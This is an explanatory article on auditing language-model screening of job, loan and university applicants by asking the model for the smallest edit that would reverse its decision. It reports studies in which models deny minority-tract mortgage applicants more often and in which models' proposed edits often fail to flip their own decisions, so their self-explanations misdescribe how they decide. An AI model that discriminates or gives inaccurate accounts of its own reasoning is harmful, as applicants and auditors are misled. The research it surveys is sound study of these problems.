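# Auditing language model screening decisions with the model's own counterfactual edits

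## How language models screen applicants and what a self-audit asks of them

Large language models are programs that learn from very large bodies of text to follow written instructions and write answers. Employers, lenders and universities can give one an application and get back a yes-or-no screening decision, such as whether to interview a candidate, approve a loan or admit a student. In a self-audit, an auditor checks for discrimination by asking the model for the smallest change to the application that would have reversed its decision. If the model's edit removes a women's club from a résumé or moves a borrower to another neighbourhood, the auditor has reason to suspect that sex or race played a part.

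The method is easy to run because an auditor only needs to send the model text, without access to its inner workings or a stock of made-up applicants. But the model's answer is also just text, so it may not describe how the model decides.

### From application to decision

Most of the published detail concerns hiring. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) says that roughly 90% of employers "allegedly" use AI to filter or rank candidates, but this figure covers AI tools of every kind.

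*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes how a résumé screener built on a language model works. The employer supplies the job requirements and a set of screening rules, which govern how an assessment of those requirements leads to the next stage. The software combines both with the applicant's text in a prompt, the written input to the model. The software stores the model's judgment and any stated reasons, and a recruiter or another automatic rule then acts on the judgment.

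Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) published a sample screening prompt in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*. They work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software. The prompt tells the model to act as a neutral evaluator and lists six criteria, including relevant past roles, skills, seniority and education, with extra weight for recent experience. It asks for step-by-step reasoning. Its last sentence, in capitals, forbids judging candidates on nationality, disability, religion, sexuality, gender, family status or race, but does not mention age.

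Roy and colleagues compared six forms of output for screening models, including a shortlist-or-reject decision, a mark from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100 and a ranking of several candidates. The form matters for a self-audit because only a yes-or-no decision can flip. In one test, MiniMax-M3 scored applicants for a software engineering job. Its average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications from the résumé, and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. When they asked the same model for a shortlist-or-reject decision, it shortlisted every version every time. An auditor who saw only the decisions would have concluded that the qualifications made no difference. The auditor could also miss a penalty for race or sex if it never lowered an applicant's assessment enough to change the decision.

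If a system turns scores into decisions, someone has to choose a cut-off. Anzenberg and colleagues used the median score, which makes one applicant's result depend on who else applied. Roy and colleagues used the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no answers, which was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An edit that raised an applicant's score from 60 to 75 would reverse the decision with a cut-off of 73 but not with one of 53.

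Some commercial products, such as Talent Fit, come close to making a pure screening decision. The software company Employ offers Talent Fit in its recruiting products Lever, JazzHR and Jobvite. According to Lever's *Talent Fit AI Brief*, an undated help page that mentions a release of autumn 2025, the tool strips identifying details from each résumé, then prompts an outside company's language model to act as a recruiter, compare the résumé with the job description, and disregard age, race, gender and disability. The recruiter gets a yes or no on whether the candidate fits, plus an explanation. Employ does not name the model on that page and does not normally notify customers when it switches models, so an audit of the tool can go out of date without the employer knowing.

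The recruiting platform Ashby has the model judge applicants on separate criteria. According to Ashby's *AI-Assisted Application Review*, also undated, recruiters write each criterion as a short prompt. The model marks every applicant as meeting it, not meeting it or undecided, and gives reasons. Recruiters can sort applicants by the percentage of criteria met, filter them by result and act on the filtered group in bulk. If a recruiter rejects everyone below some percentage without opening a résumé, the model has in effect made the decision.

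It is hard to establish how often that happens. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about automated recruitment, whether or not it used language models. The ICO concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many of the employers using automation were probably relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The employers had volunteered, and the ICO stressed that it had not carried out an audit or investigation.

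Virginia Tech, a public university in the United States, gives its model less authority. According to the university's *FAQs* (2025), a staff member and a language model each score every application essay in the 2025–26 admissions round, which selects students to start in autumn 2026. A second person steps in when the two scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale, and staff make all the final admissions decisions. The university made the change because of the volume of applications. It had received 57,622 the year before for 7,000 places, as Gecker (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*. Because the model scores essays and does not admit or refuse applicants, anyone running a self-audit would first have to decide how large a score change counts as a flip.

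### Protected characteristics, proxies and two kinds of discrimination

A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law forbids or limits discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability. Deleting it from the file does not remove it from the decision, because other permitted details, called proxies, carry the same information. Anzenberg and colleagues recall that in 2018 an Amazon résumé-ranking tool was found to have learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

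In lending, an address can also signal race. In an experiment that did not use a lender's working system, *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) gave real mortgage applications to four small open models: Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B (version 0.3), Llama 3.1 8B and a finance model called Llama-Open-Finance-8B. It submitted each application twice with identical finances, once with a minority census tract (a small statistical district) and once with a White one. Three of the four models denied the minority-tract version significantly more often, by as much as 20.6 percentage points.

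US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a university demands higher test scores from applicants of one race. Disparate impact means that a neutral criterion burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. For instance, a preference for the children of graduates mentions no protected characteristic, but it can greatly disadvantage groups that the university seldom admitted a generation ago.

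A common first test for disparate impact in hiring is the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination. The auditor divides the selection rate of the least selected group by that of the most selected group, and a result below 0.8 is a warning sign. When Anzenberg and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, it scored 59.3% of Native American or Alaska Native candidates above the cutoff and 76.6% of Asian candidates, a ratio of 0.774. They were comparing GPT-4o with their employer's product, which passed. The ratio does not show whether differences in qualifications account for the gap.

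### The nearest change that would have altered the outcome

The central idea of the self-audit comes from research on explaining automated decisions. To explain why software classified a document as it did, David Martens and Foster Provost (2014) found words whose removal would change the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the idea its best-known form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without making companies reveal how their software works.

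They called such a statement a counterfactual explanation. It names the facts that led to the outcome and the different values that would have led to another, with everything else unchanged. Many changes might do that, and the ideal one describes the "closest possible world", in which as little as possible differs from the facts. For a yes-or-no decision this amounts to

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

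Here x is the application as submitted, and x′ is any altered version. The function f is the decision-maker, which takes an application and returns yes or no. The distance d(x, x′) measures how far the altered version is from the original. The condition on the right limits the choice to versions that get the opposite decision, and "arg min" picks the one with the smallest distance, which is labeled x*.

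The nearest counterfactual then depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues recommended dividing the change in each variable by how much that variable typically varies, then adding up the results, so that £1,000 of income counts for little if incomes in the data are spread widely. They showed why this matters using a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For one white student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, they looked for the nearest change that would have brought the predicted grade down to the average. Without rescaling, that change included an impossible grade average of −1.6. After they rescaled the variables, it was a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1. A résumé written in ordinary prose has no such variables to rescale, so an auditor has to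 decide whether to count altered words, altered facts or something else.

The law school example also suggests how counterfactuals could be used in an audit. For the Black students whose results the researchers printed, the nearest counterfactual included a change of race to white. Wachter and colleagues reasoned that if the nearest counterfactual changes a person's race, that person's treatment depends on race, but they warned that the absence of such a change doesn't prove that race played no part. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to hiring, arguing that counterfactuals could have exposed the bias in Amazon's tool if gender or words associated with women had kept appearing in them.

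### The self-audit loop

Wachter and colleagues found their counterfactuals with a search algorithm that tried altered inputs on the network. An auditor can instead ask a language model for a counterfactual directly. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) studies these self-generated counterfactuals, in which the model that made the decision also proposes the edit that would reverse it. The model need not carry out the search in the formula, so its answer is in effect a prediction about its own behaviour and needs to be checked.

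Marta Reyes, an invented applicant, applies for a job as a payroll analyst. In the prompt, the employer asks for at least three years in payroll and, as in Eightfold's sample, gives extra weight to recent experience. Reyes worked in payroll for five years and then took two years of parental leave. The model rejects her.

The auditor continues the conversation and asks for the smallest change to the résumé that would have led to an interview. The model proposes replacing the two years of leave with two more years in the last job.

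To check the proposed edit, the auditor starts a fresh run, a new call to the model that contains the same instructions and the edited résumé but nothing from the earlier conversation. Mayne and colleagues insist on this separation because seeing its first answer can bias the model's second. If the fresh run ends in an interview, the model has found an edit that flips the decision. If it ends in another rejection, the model mispredicted its own behavior, and its proposal does not show why it rejected Reyes. A single fresh run is weak evidence either way, since a model can respond differently to identical inputs. Roy and colleagues called each of their models 20 times per résumé for that reason. Rerunning the original résumé also helps, because the edit has made less difference if the model would have interviewed the applicant half the time anyway.

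Validity is the share of proposed edits, over many applications, that reverse the decision in a fresh run. Minimality is how close a proposed edit comes to the smallest one that would have worked. A self-audit needs both, but the models that Mayne and colleagues tested in 2025 seldom achieved them together.

The auditor's last step is to interpret the edit. The auditor would mark parental leave as a proxy for sex, since more women than men take long periods of it. But the same edit also gave Reyes two more years of recent payroll work, which the employer had asked for, and the auditor can't tell from the result which of the two changed the decision. A further edit that kept the gap but relabelled it as travel would help to separate them. If the model had instead suggested adding a payroll certificate, the auditor would have noted an ordinary job criterion and moved on to the next rejected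 applicant. With a tool such as Talent Fit, which first removes names and other identifying details, the audit can reveal only the proxies that remain in the text.

A correspondence audit tests screening from outside by submitting matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the applicant's name, and comparing the outcomes. The auditor chooses which characteristic to test, whereas in a self-audit the model proposes the change.

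For the loop to work, the edit must flip the decision in a fresh run, and a court or regulator must give it some weight. The edit must also reveal the criterion that mattered, which a flip alone may not do, because several quite different edits might have flipped the same decision.

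## How a model is asked for a decision-flipping edit, and how often the edit works

The wording of an auditor's request for a decision-flipping edit has a large effect on the result. If the auditor asks only for a different outcome, models tend to change so much of the application that the decision almost has to flip. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they usually change too little, and the decision stays the same. Researchers have measured both problems, mostly on simple prediction tasks and on models that developers have since replaced.

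### Asking for the edit

The procedure of asking a model for an edit and testing it in a fresh run goes back to *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024). The paper illustrates it with a hiring decision. Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B reads a résumé for a senior software engineering job and answers that the candidate is not a good fit. Asked for a minimal edit of five words or fewer that would turn the answer into a yes, the model replaces a bachelor's degree in biology with one in computer science. In a new session, it judges the edited résumé a good fit.

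Madsen and colleagues call an edit faithful if it passes this check, but passing shows only that the edit is valid. The résumé was an illustration. They tested models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on film reviews, reading-comprehension questions and pairs of passages. Llama 2 70B's edits worked only on the film reviews. Madsen and colleagues warned that a failed edit is less informative than a successful one, because a different wording of the request might have worked.

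To use their method for screening, an auditor has to make one change and ask for the opposite of whatever the model decided, as later researchers did. The original researchers asked for the opposite of the correct answer, but a résumé has no agreed correct answer. Their approach also meant discarding every text the model had misjudged. If a model had mistaken a favourable review for a hostile one and was then asked for a hostile version, it could return the text unchanged and still seem to have flipped its answer.

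The loosest request specifies the desired outcome but not the size of the change. Mayne and colleagues told the model to revise the data so that it would have given the other of two possible answers. In a stricter version, they also asked for the smallest such change, so that the revised case would "fall just the other side of your internal decision boundary". The decision boundary separates the cases a model accepts from those it rejects. Because "smallest" can mean different things, the stricter prompt also explained how the researchers would measure the size of a change.

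An auditor can also ask the model to list the reasons for its decision and then change only the details on that list. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) used this method to keep edits small.

For Marta Reyes, the payroll analyst rejected after two years of parental leave, the loose request might produce a résumé with ten years in payroll, a new certificate and no leave. The strict request might shorten the leave by a month. If the model first listed its reasons and named only the leave, it could not add a certificate.

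### Why the earlier conversation distorts the check

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Two of their six datasets resemble screening. DiscrimEval has 70 invented cases, such as whether to grant someone a loan or a medical treatment, and the person would always want a yes. The researchers made every person a 20-year-old white woman, so their results show whether edits work, not whether the models discriminate. FolkTexts describes people from 2018 US census data by details such as age, education and occupation, and the model judges whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year.

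They checked the edits both in a fresh run and in the original conversation, where the model could still see its first answer and the request for an edit. The table shows the percentage of edits made after the loose request that produced the requested answer. It leaves out Gemma 2 9B, which produced usable edits for only 16% of the DiscrimEval cases and for almost none of the people in FolkTexts.

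| Model | DiscrimEval, fresh run | DiscrimEval, conversation in view | FolkTexts, fresh run | FolkTexts, conversation in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 9 | 6 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90 | 77 | 67 | 99 |
| Mistral 7B | 86 | 73 | 68 | 99 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 84 | 90 | 53 | 99 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 84 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 84 | 66 | 34 | 50 |

Leaving the earlier conversation visible inflated the success rate of most models' edits on FolkTexts. Llama 3.3 70B's edits worked 99% of the time when it could see the conversation, but 67% of the time in fresh runs. Madsen and colleagues had warned that a model may give the requested answer only because it can still see the request.

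The effect was even larger on school arithmetic problems, where the model had to revise a problem so that it had a particular answer. Mistral Small's answers to its own revised problems matched the target 86% of the time when it could see the earlier conversation, but never in fresh runs without it, so the model probably took the number from the request.

On DiscrimEval, checking the edits in the original conversation lowered the apparent success rate for five of the seven models, possibly because these models repeated their first decision when it was still in their context. With only 70 cases, a single case changes a percentage by more than a point, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little. The larger gaps show that a check in the original conversation measures the conversation's influence as well as the edit's.

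The auditor can ask for the edit in the conversation where the model made its decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of asking, each with ten models on two tasks, and checked the resulting edits separately. In 12 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the edits flipped the decision most often when the model could still see its first decision while writing them.

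Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that asking for reasons first lowered the edits' validity on DiscrimEval for all seven models in fresh runs. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 90% to 47%. Its successful edits also changed less of the text, 11% instead of 30%, so some of the failures may have come from edits that were too small. On FolkTexts, the same model's validity barely changed, from 67% to 69%. But when the earlier conversation was in view, only 18% of its edits seemed to work, compared with 99% after the loose request.

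Dehghanighobadi and colleagues published the work in November 2025 and concluded that models' decisions often disagree with the edits they propose. Their remarks on model size are less reliable. In a September 2025 revision, they write that smaller models tended to produce valid edits more often than larger ones from the same family. But when they compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on six datasets using the loose request, the larger model had higher validity in 12 of the 18 pairs and the smaller one in five, with one tie. They also describe Gemma 2 27B as an exception that beat its smaller relative at judging how two sentences relate, but it scored 23% on that task and the smaller model scored 91%.

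### Measuring the size of an edit

Validity alone is a weak test, because a model could pass it every time by turning each rejected application into a perfect one. The auditor would then learn only that the model accepts perfect applicants. To tell whether an edit is larger than necessary, the auditor has to measure its size and know the size of the smallest edit that would have flipped the decision.

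Mayne and colleagues measured size with Gower's distance, which the statistician John Gower published in 1971. For each detail in the application, one divides the change by the full range of values that the detail can take. The distance is the average of the results:

$$d(x, x') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{range}_k}$$

Here p is the number of details, $x_k$ is the original value of detail k, and $x'_k$ is its edited value. A distance of 0 means nothing changed, and a distance of 1 means every detail moved from one end of its range to the other. Ordered categories, such as levels of education, count by rank. A category without an order, such as sex, counts as 0 if it stays the same and 1 if it changes. A change of sex therefore adds as much to the distance as a move from the lowest age to the highest, so small edits are unlikely to include one.

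Excess distance is the amount by which an edit overshoots. It is the distance from the original application x to the proposed edit x′, minus the distance from x to the nearest version that gets the opposite decision, x*:

$$\text{excess distance} = d(x, x') - d(x, x^{*})$$

Suppose the payroll employer's form records only two details: years of payroll work, from 0 to 20, and years since the last payroll job, from 0 to 10. Reyes has 5 and 2. The auditor runs all 231 possible forms through the model and finds that the nearest one to get an interview has 5 years of work and a gap of 1 year. Its distance from the original is (0/20 + 1/10) / 2 = 0.05. The model proposes 7 years of work and no gap, at a distance of (2/20 + 2/10) / 2 = 0.15. This edit flips the decision, with an excess distance of 0.15 - 0.05 = 0.10. If the model had instead proposed 6 years of work and the same 2-year gap, Reyes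 would still have been rejected, because that edit's distance of 0.025 is smaller than the nearest flip's.

Mayne and colleagues average the excess distance of the decision-flipping edits across a set of applications. They also report the exact-match rate, the share of all edits that match a nearest flip. Suppose a model proposes edits for four applicants, and three of them flip the decision, with excess distances of 0, 0.10 and 0.20. Its validity is 75%, its mean excess distance is 0.10 and its exact-match rate is 25%. Because the mean excludes failed edits, a model whose edits nearly always fail can still have a very low mean excess distance.

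### Edits that overshoot and edits that fall short

The nearest flip is normally unknown, because nobody can run every possible résumé through a model. Mayne and colleagues built three datasets small enough to run in full. The income data describes each person only by age and education, and the model judges whether the person earns more than $50,000. The 80 ages and 24 levels of education make 1,920 combinations. The house-price data contains 1,600 combinations of floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and the model judges whether the house costs more than $1.5 million. The heart-disease data contains 1,936 combinations of age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

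The researchers collected each model's answer to every combination, which gave them a complete map of its decision boundary. They could then look up whether an edit flipped the answer and which combination with a flipped answer was nearest. The model did not have to be right about incomes or house prices, because the researchers compared its edits only with its own answers.

They tested seven models. Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and two models from DeepSeek's R1 series have freely available weights. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o3 are commercial models. The DeepSeek models and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. The table shows the results for the income data, with validity and exact match in percent.

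| Model | Validity, loose request | Excess distance, loose request | Validity, strict request | Excess distance, strict request | Exact match, strict request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.5 | 0.15 | 50.0 | 0.02 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0 | 0.14 | 15.2 | 0.03 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89.0 | 0.11 | 10.5 | 0.01 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 92.5 | 0.06 | 10.3 | 0.01 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.5 | 0.11 | 67.1 | 0.02 | 20.7 |
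| GPT-4.1 | 99.5 | 0.15 | 51.5 | 0.03 | 31.1 |
| o3 | 100.0 | 0.16 | 49.6 | 0.02 | 26.2 |

The loose request produced edits that nearly always flipped the decision but changed much more than necessary. Average validity on the income data was 97%, and o3's edits worked every time on all three datasets. But o3 overshot the nearest flip by an average of 16% of the full span on income, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with the maximum area and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. A similar edit in a résumé screen would describe the ideal candidate rather than the smallest change that would reverse the rejection.

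By contrast, edits made under the strict request usually failed to flip the decision. Average validity fell from 97% to 36% on the income data, and from similarly high levels to roughly 20% on house prices and 27% on heart disease. The edits that did work were very close to the smallest change that would flip the decision.

In one of the researchers' illustrations, a model judges that a 65-year-old with a sixth-grade education earns less than $50,000. Given the loose request, the model changes the person to a 35-year-old with a bachelor's degree, who is far across the decision boundary. Because this edit changes both age and education, it leaves the same ambiguity as the edit to Reyes's leave. Given the strict request, the model changes only the age, to 55, and the edit fails because the model still places the person below $50,000. The Gower distance from the original person is about 0.45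 for the first edit and about 0.06 for the second.

No model found the nearest flip more than 32% of the time on any dataset. Over all models and datasets, the average exact-match rate was 2.9% with the loose request, which left the size of the edit open, and 14.9% with the strict one, which asked for the smallest edit. But on the income data, DeepSeek-R1 70B did worse with the strict request, finding the nearest flip in 4.2% of cases, compared with 19.7% with the loose one.

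An auditor who discards every edit that fails in a fresh run will do better than these averages suggest. With the strict request, about half of GPT-4.1's edits to the income data worked, and about three in five of those were nearest flips. But a tiny edit can work only if the application was already close to the boundary, so the edits that pass the check will come mostly from borderline applicants. If a model penalised women heavily enough to push them far below the boundary, the strict request might produce few usable edits for them.

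The loose request's near-perfect validity is also partly due to the task being simple. DeepSeek-R1 32B's edits worked 89% of the time on the income data but only 34% on FolkTexts, which asks the same question but gives more details about each person. Mayne and colleagues gave the models only two details and a list of allowed values, so a model could flip the answer by picking a favourable age and a good degree. They expect it to be even harder for models to make edits that are both valid and minimal in realistic data, where there are many more possible changes.

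### Ruling out simpler explanations

The strict request might have failed for reasons that had little to do with how well a model predicts its own decisions. Mayne and colleagues tested several of these reasons, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B.

The wording of the prompt made little difference. o3 wrote 20 versions of both the loose and the strict request, and none of them led Llama to edits that were both valid and minimal. The results did not depend on Gower's distance either. With three other measures of distance, Llama's edits worked every time after the loose request and about 12% of the time after the strict one. The paper describes this as a test on house prices, but its figures for Gower's distance come from the income data, so the comparison may mix two datasets.

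Edits might also fail because the model's decision boundary shifts from run to run. To test this, the researchers worded the income question in 50 different ways and ran Llama with a setting that increases randomness. Its answers stayed the same except in a narrow band around the boundary. Of the edits that had originally failed, 91.4% also failed under all 50 versions. The test covered only one model on the simplest dataset, and real screening decisions may be less stable.

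Finally, a model might fail because it cannot work out which of several edits is the smallest. The researchers showed each model a house and four alternatives and asked which alternative was closest by Gower's distance, a test on which guessing would score 25%. The four models that answered without written reasoning scored between 58% and 72%, so poor arithmetic may explain some of their failures. But o3 scored 100%, and the two DeepSeek models scored about 99% and almost 100%. The DeepSeek models still had the lowest validity on the income data with the strict request, at about 10%. They could measure a change correctly but misjudged whether it would flip their answer, which suggests that they could not predict their own decisions.

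### Larger models and closeness to the original text

Kalyvas and colleagues reported more encouraging results in September 2026, although their models dated from 2024. They tested four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and six of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one statement followed from another. The researchers then asked them to make minimal changes to the text that would flip their answers.

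Larger models succeeded much more often. Averaged over three ways of asking, the smallest Llama model's edits flipped its answer on 4% of the film reviews, and the largest model's edits did so on 89%. For Qwen, the figures were 12% and 87%. Across both tasks and all settings, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. This fits the tables in Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' paper better than its text.

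Most of the increase occurred among the smaller models, and it cannot continue at that pace because the flip rate cannot exceed 100%. With the basic request, Qwen flipped 22% of its answers on film reviews at 3 billion parameters and 65% at 7 billion. Between 32 and 72 billion, the rate rose only from 92% to 94%.

Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relation between a model's general ability and how often its edits were both valid and minimal. The choice of models does not explain the disagreement. With the basic request, which asks for minimal changes, Llama 3.1 70B flipped its answer on 82% of the film reviews and 87% of the statement pairs. With Mayne and colleagues' strict request, Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size, flipped its answer only 10% to 25% of the time, depending on the dataset.

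A more likely explanation is that the two groups set different tasks and meant different things by a minimal edit. Kalyvas and colleagues measured closeness, or how much of the original text survives, by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other and dividing by the length of the longer text. The edits were small by this measure, but it doesn't measure how far an edit goes past the decision boundary. For example, changing an applicant's age from 65 to 35 replaces one character, the same as changing it from 65 to 66.

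The two measures can be far apart for the same model. After the loose request, Llama 3.3 70B's successful edits changed only 9% of the text on FolkTexts, but on Mayne and colleagues' income data, which poses the same question, they overshot the nearest flip by 14% of the full span.

Closeness also depends on the length of the document. In the single-sentence film reviews that Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used, Llama 3.3 70B's successful edits changed 42% of the text. In the longer reviews that Kalyvas and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 70B changed about 12%. On a two-page résumé, almost any edit to one job would change only a small share of the text.

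Nobody can tell whether an edit to ordinary prose is minimal, because nobody knows the smallest edit that would flip the decision. Kalyvas and colleagues make the same point and do not claim that their edits are the smallest possible. Mayne and colleagues could measure minimality only because they had reduced each case to a few details and tested every combination. An auditor of real résumés can measure directly whether an edit is valid, but cannot confirm that it is minimal. At best, the auditor can show that it was larger than necessary by finding a smaller edit that also works.

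Film reviews are also an easy case for this test. In a sample exchange, the model changes a few words so that a review calling a film dull and predictable now calls it engaging and enjoyable, which makes the new answer obvious. The basic prompt referred only to what "the classifier" would predict, so it did not tell the model that it was explaining its own decision. A model can pass this test by knowing what a favourable review looks like. A self-audit needs more than such general knowledge, because a model's penalty for a career gap or a women's club may not match anything that people in general would expect.

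For the same reason, an auditor should be wary of edits that look sensible. Kalyvas and colleagues checked how many of each model's changes fell on words that human readers had marked as evidence for the answer, and larger models scored higher. On this measure, an edit that exposed a discriminatory criterion could count as a mistake, because no reader would have marked the word "women's" as a good reason to reject someone. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. They likewise found that the models' explanations largely agreed with human judgment, but a gap remained between perceived and actual reasoning.

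When a model listed its reasons first, its edits tended to stay closer to the original and match the human markings better. The effect on how often the edits worked was mixed, although Kalyvas and colleagues write that listing reasons made success less likely. Compared with the basic request, the share of successful edits rose in 11 of 20 cases but fell on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models. With the 72-billion-parameter model, it dropped from 94% to 83% on film reviews. Since Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also saw declines on DiscrimEval, an auditor should compare this method with a plain request before using it.

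*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) also finds, across 75 models from 13 families, that larger and more capable models give more faithful explanations. However, it tests whether explanations convey the factors responsible for a decision, not whether a proposed edit would reverse it.

The newest models with reported validity rates in these papers are GPT-4.1 and o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Later models may well propose edits that work more often, but the loose request already brought validity close to 100% in Mayne and colleagues' tests, so a high rate alone would show little progress. A higher exact-match rate on data where the nearest flip is known would be a better sign of progress. The papers report no measurements on real applications for jobs, loans or university places. To find out how often a screening model's edits work,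 an employer would have to test the model on the applications it receives.

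## What a decision-flipping edit can and cannot show about discrimination

Even a model that predicted its own decisions perfectly could pass a self-audit while discriminating. Suppose every edit it proposes flips the decision in a fresh run, and no smaller edit would. Those edits still may not involve the criterion that makes the decision unfair.

Such edits can therefore show that a protected characteristic mattered, but not that it didn't. If an edit changes only that characteristic and flips the decision each time the auditor repeats the test, the characteristic mattered in that case. If the smallest edit that flips the decision changes something else, the characteristic may still have mattered, as Wachter and colleagues warned in 2017. A small invented example shows how much an auditor could miss.

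### A biased rule with harmless-looking edits

An employer scores applicants from two groups, A and B, and accepts anyone with 60 points or more:

$$\text{score} = 10 \times \text{years of experience} + 5 \times \text{degree} - 4 \times \text{group B}$$

"Degree" is 1 for graduates and 0 for everyone else, and "group B" is 1 for members of that group and 0 for members of group A. The rule explicitly subtracts four points from everyone in group B, so a graduate needs 5.5 years of experience to get in if they are in group A and 5.9 years if they are in group B.

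A group B graduate with 5.2 years scores 52 + 5 − 4 = 53, so the employer rejects the application. Changing the group to A raises the score to 57, which is still too low. An auditor who tried only this edit would see no change in the decision, even though the rule subtracts four points from every applicant in group B.

A group B graduate with 5.6 years of experience scores 57. Changing the group raises the score to 61 and flips the decision. Adding 0.3 years also flips it, by bringing the score to exactly 60.

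Among group B graduates, changing the group reverses the decision only for those with at least 5.5 but less than 5.9 years. If the rejected graduates were spread evenly between 0 and 5.9 years, about 7% of them would fall in that range. The employer would have rejected the other 93% even without the penalty. Whether a penalty that didn't decide the outcome should matter legally is a separate question.

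An edit with two parts can expose the penalty in the first applicant's case. If the auditor changes the group and adds 0.3 years, the score rises from 53 to 60, and neither change alone would have been enough for acceptance. Greene and colleagues describe counterfactual explanations as irreducible, meaning that changing only some of the details in the explanation would leave the decision as it was. The auditor has to check that an edit meets this condition. Changing the group and adding five years would also get the applicant accepted, but it would show nothing about the effect of the group, because the five years alone would have been enough.

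### How the measure of distance selects the edit

For the applicant with 5.6 years, two edits work, and a request for the smallest one forces a choice between them. With Gower's distance, which averages the changes after dividing each by its range, and with experience ranging from 0 to 20 years, the two edits have these sizes:

$$\text{adding 0.3 years: } \frac{0.3/20}{3} = 0.005 \qquad\qquad \text{changing the group: } \frac{1}{3} \approx 0.333$$

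Changing the applicant's group is an edit about 67 times as large as adding 0.3 years of experience, so a truthful model would answer that the applicant needed 0.3 more years. It would give the same kind of answer for every applicant, because whenever changing the group would flip the decision, adding at most 0.4 years of experience would flip it too. A truthful minimal edit would therefore never include a change of group, even though the employer's rule explicitly penalizes group B.

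A much heavier penalty would make no difference. If the rule took 140 points from group B instead of four, a graduate from that group would need 19.5 years of experience, compared with 5.5 for a graduate from group A. The applicant with 5.6 years would be 13.9 years short. Adding those years would be an edit of distance about 0.232, still smaller than the 0.333 for changing the group.

Counting altered words gives a different result. Replacing "5.6" with "5.9" changes one word, and so does replacing "B" with "A". In a résumé, changing the first name may alter as few words as changing the number of years. The two edits are then equally small, and either is a correct answer. To interpret the answer, an auditor needs to know which measure the model used, but a model asked in ordinary words for "the smallest change" may not have applied any measure consistently.

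Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe the same problem in lending. Another year in the job might be equivalent to $5,000 of extra income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. The two lenders could then give different explanations for similar rejections. They argue that the natural way to compare changes is by the money, effort or time each would require of the applicant. But they add that explanations built around the easiest change could hide that a decision depended largely on race, and could leave people believing they had been rejected for something within their control.

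"The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons" identifies four assumptions behind counterfactual explanations. The first is that a change in a recorded detail corresponds to something a person can do. The second is that the spread of each detail's values in the data is enough to put different details on a common scale. The third is that the explanation can ignore how a change would affect the rest of the applicant's life. The fourth is that the model stays the same over time, gives only yes-or-no answers, and always responds in the same direction when a given detail increases.

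Barocas and colleagues were mainly concerned with advice to applicants, but the fourth assumption also matters for an audit. They imagine a credit model that prefers people with two to four years in their current job to people with five or more. An auditor who saw "add a year" flip one decision would be wrong to conclude that the model rewards long service. A model might also penalize women only if they have a gap in employment, and testing women without gaps would not reveal this. Lenders set interest rates as well as approving loans. If a lender approved both groups equally often but charged one of them more, changing the group would never flip an approval.

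### Asking for several edits and limiting what may change

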